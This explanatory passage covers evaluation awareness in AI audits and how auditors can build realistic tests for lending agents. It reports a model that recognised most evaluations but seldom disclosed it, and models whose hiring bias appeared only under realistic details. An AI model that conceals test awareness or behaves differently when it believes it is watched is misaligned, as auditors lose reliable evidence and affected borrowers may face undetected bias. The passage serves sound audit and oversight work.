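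A model's silence about being tested is not good evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Realistic details can change a result considerably. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that showed little racial or gender bias in simple hiring tasks. When they added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The details may have made the models less likely to treat the task as a test, but the study does not establish this. The details also changed the task itself, and Heckman and Siegelman's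 argument implies that stricter selection can change a gap without any change in bias.

A loan auditor should run the test inside a copy of the lender's real system, with its usual forms, instructions and supporting documents. The agent should see one version of a file at a time, mixed with ordinary applications, and keep no memory of the other versions. In a separate session, the auditor can show the agent a sample of the requests it received and ask an open question about their purpose. If the agent often mentions a test, the auditor should find out which details suggested one and repeat that part with more realistic files. Borrowers are more likely to face a preference that appears only with the realistic files than one that appears only with the original files.
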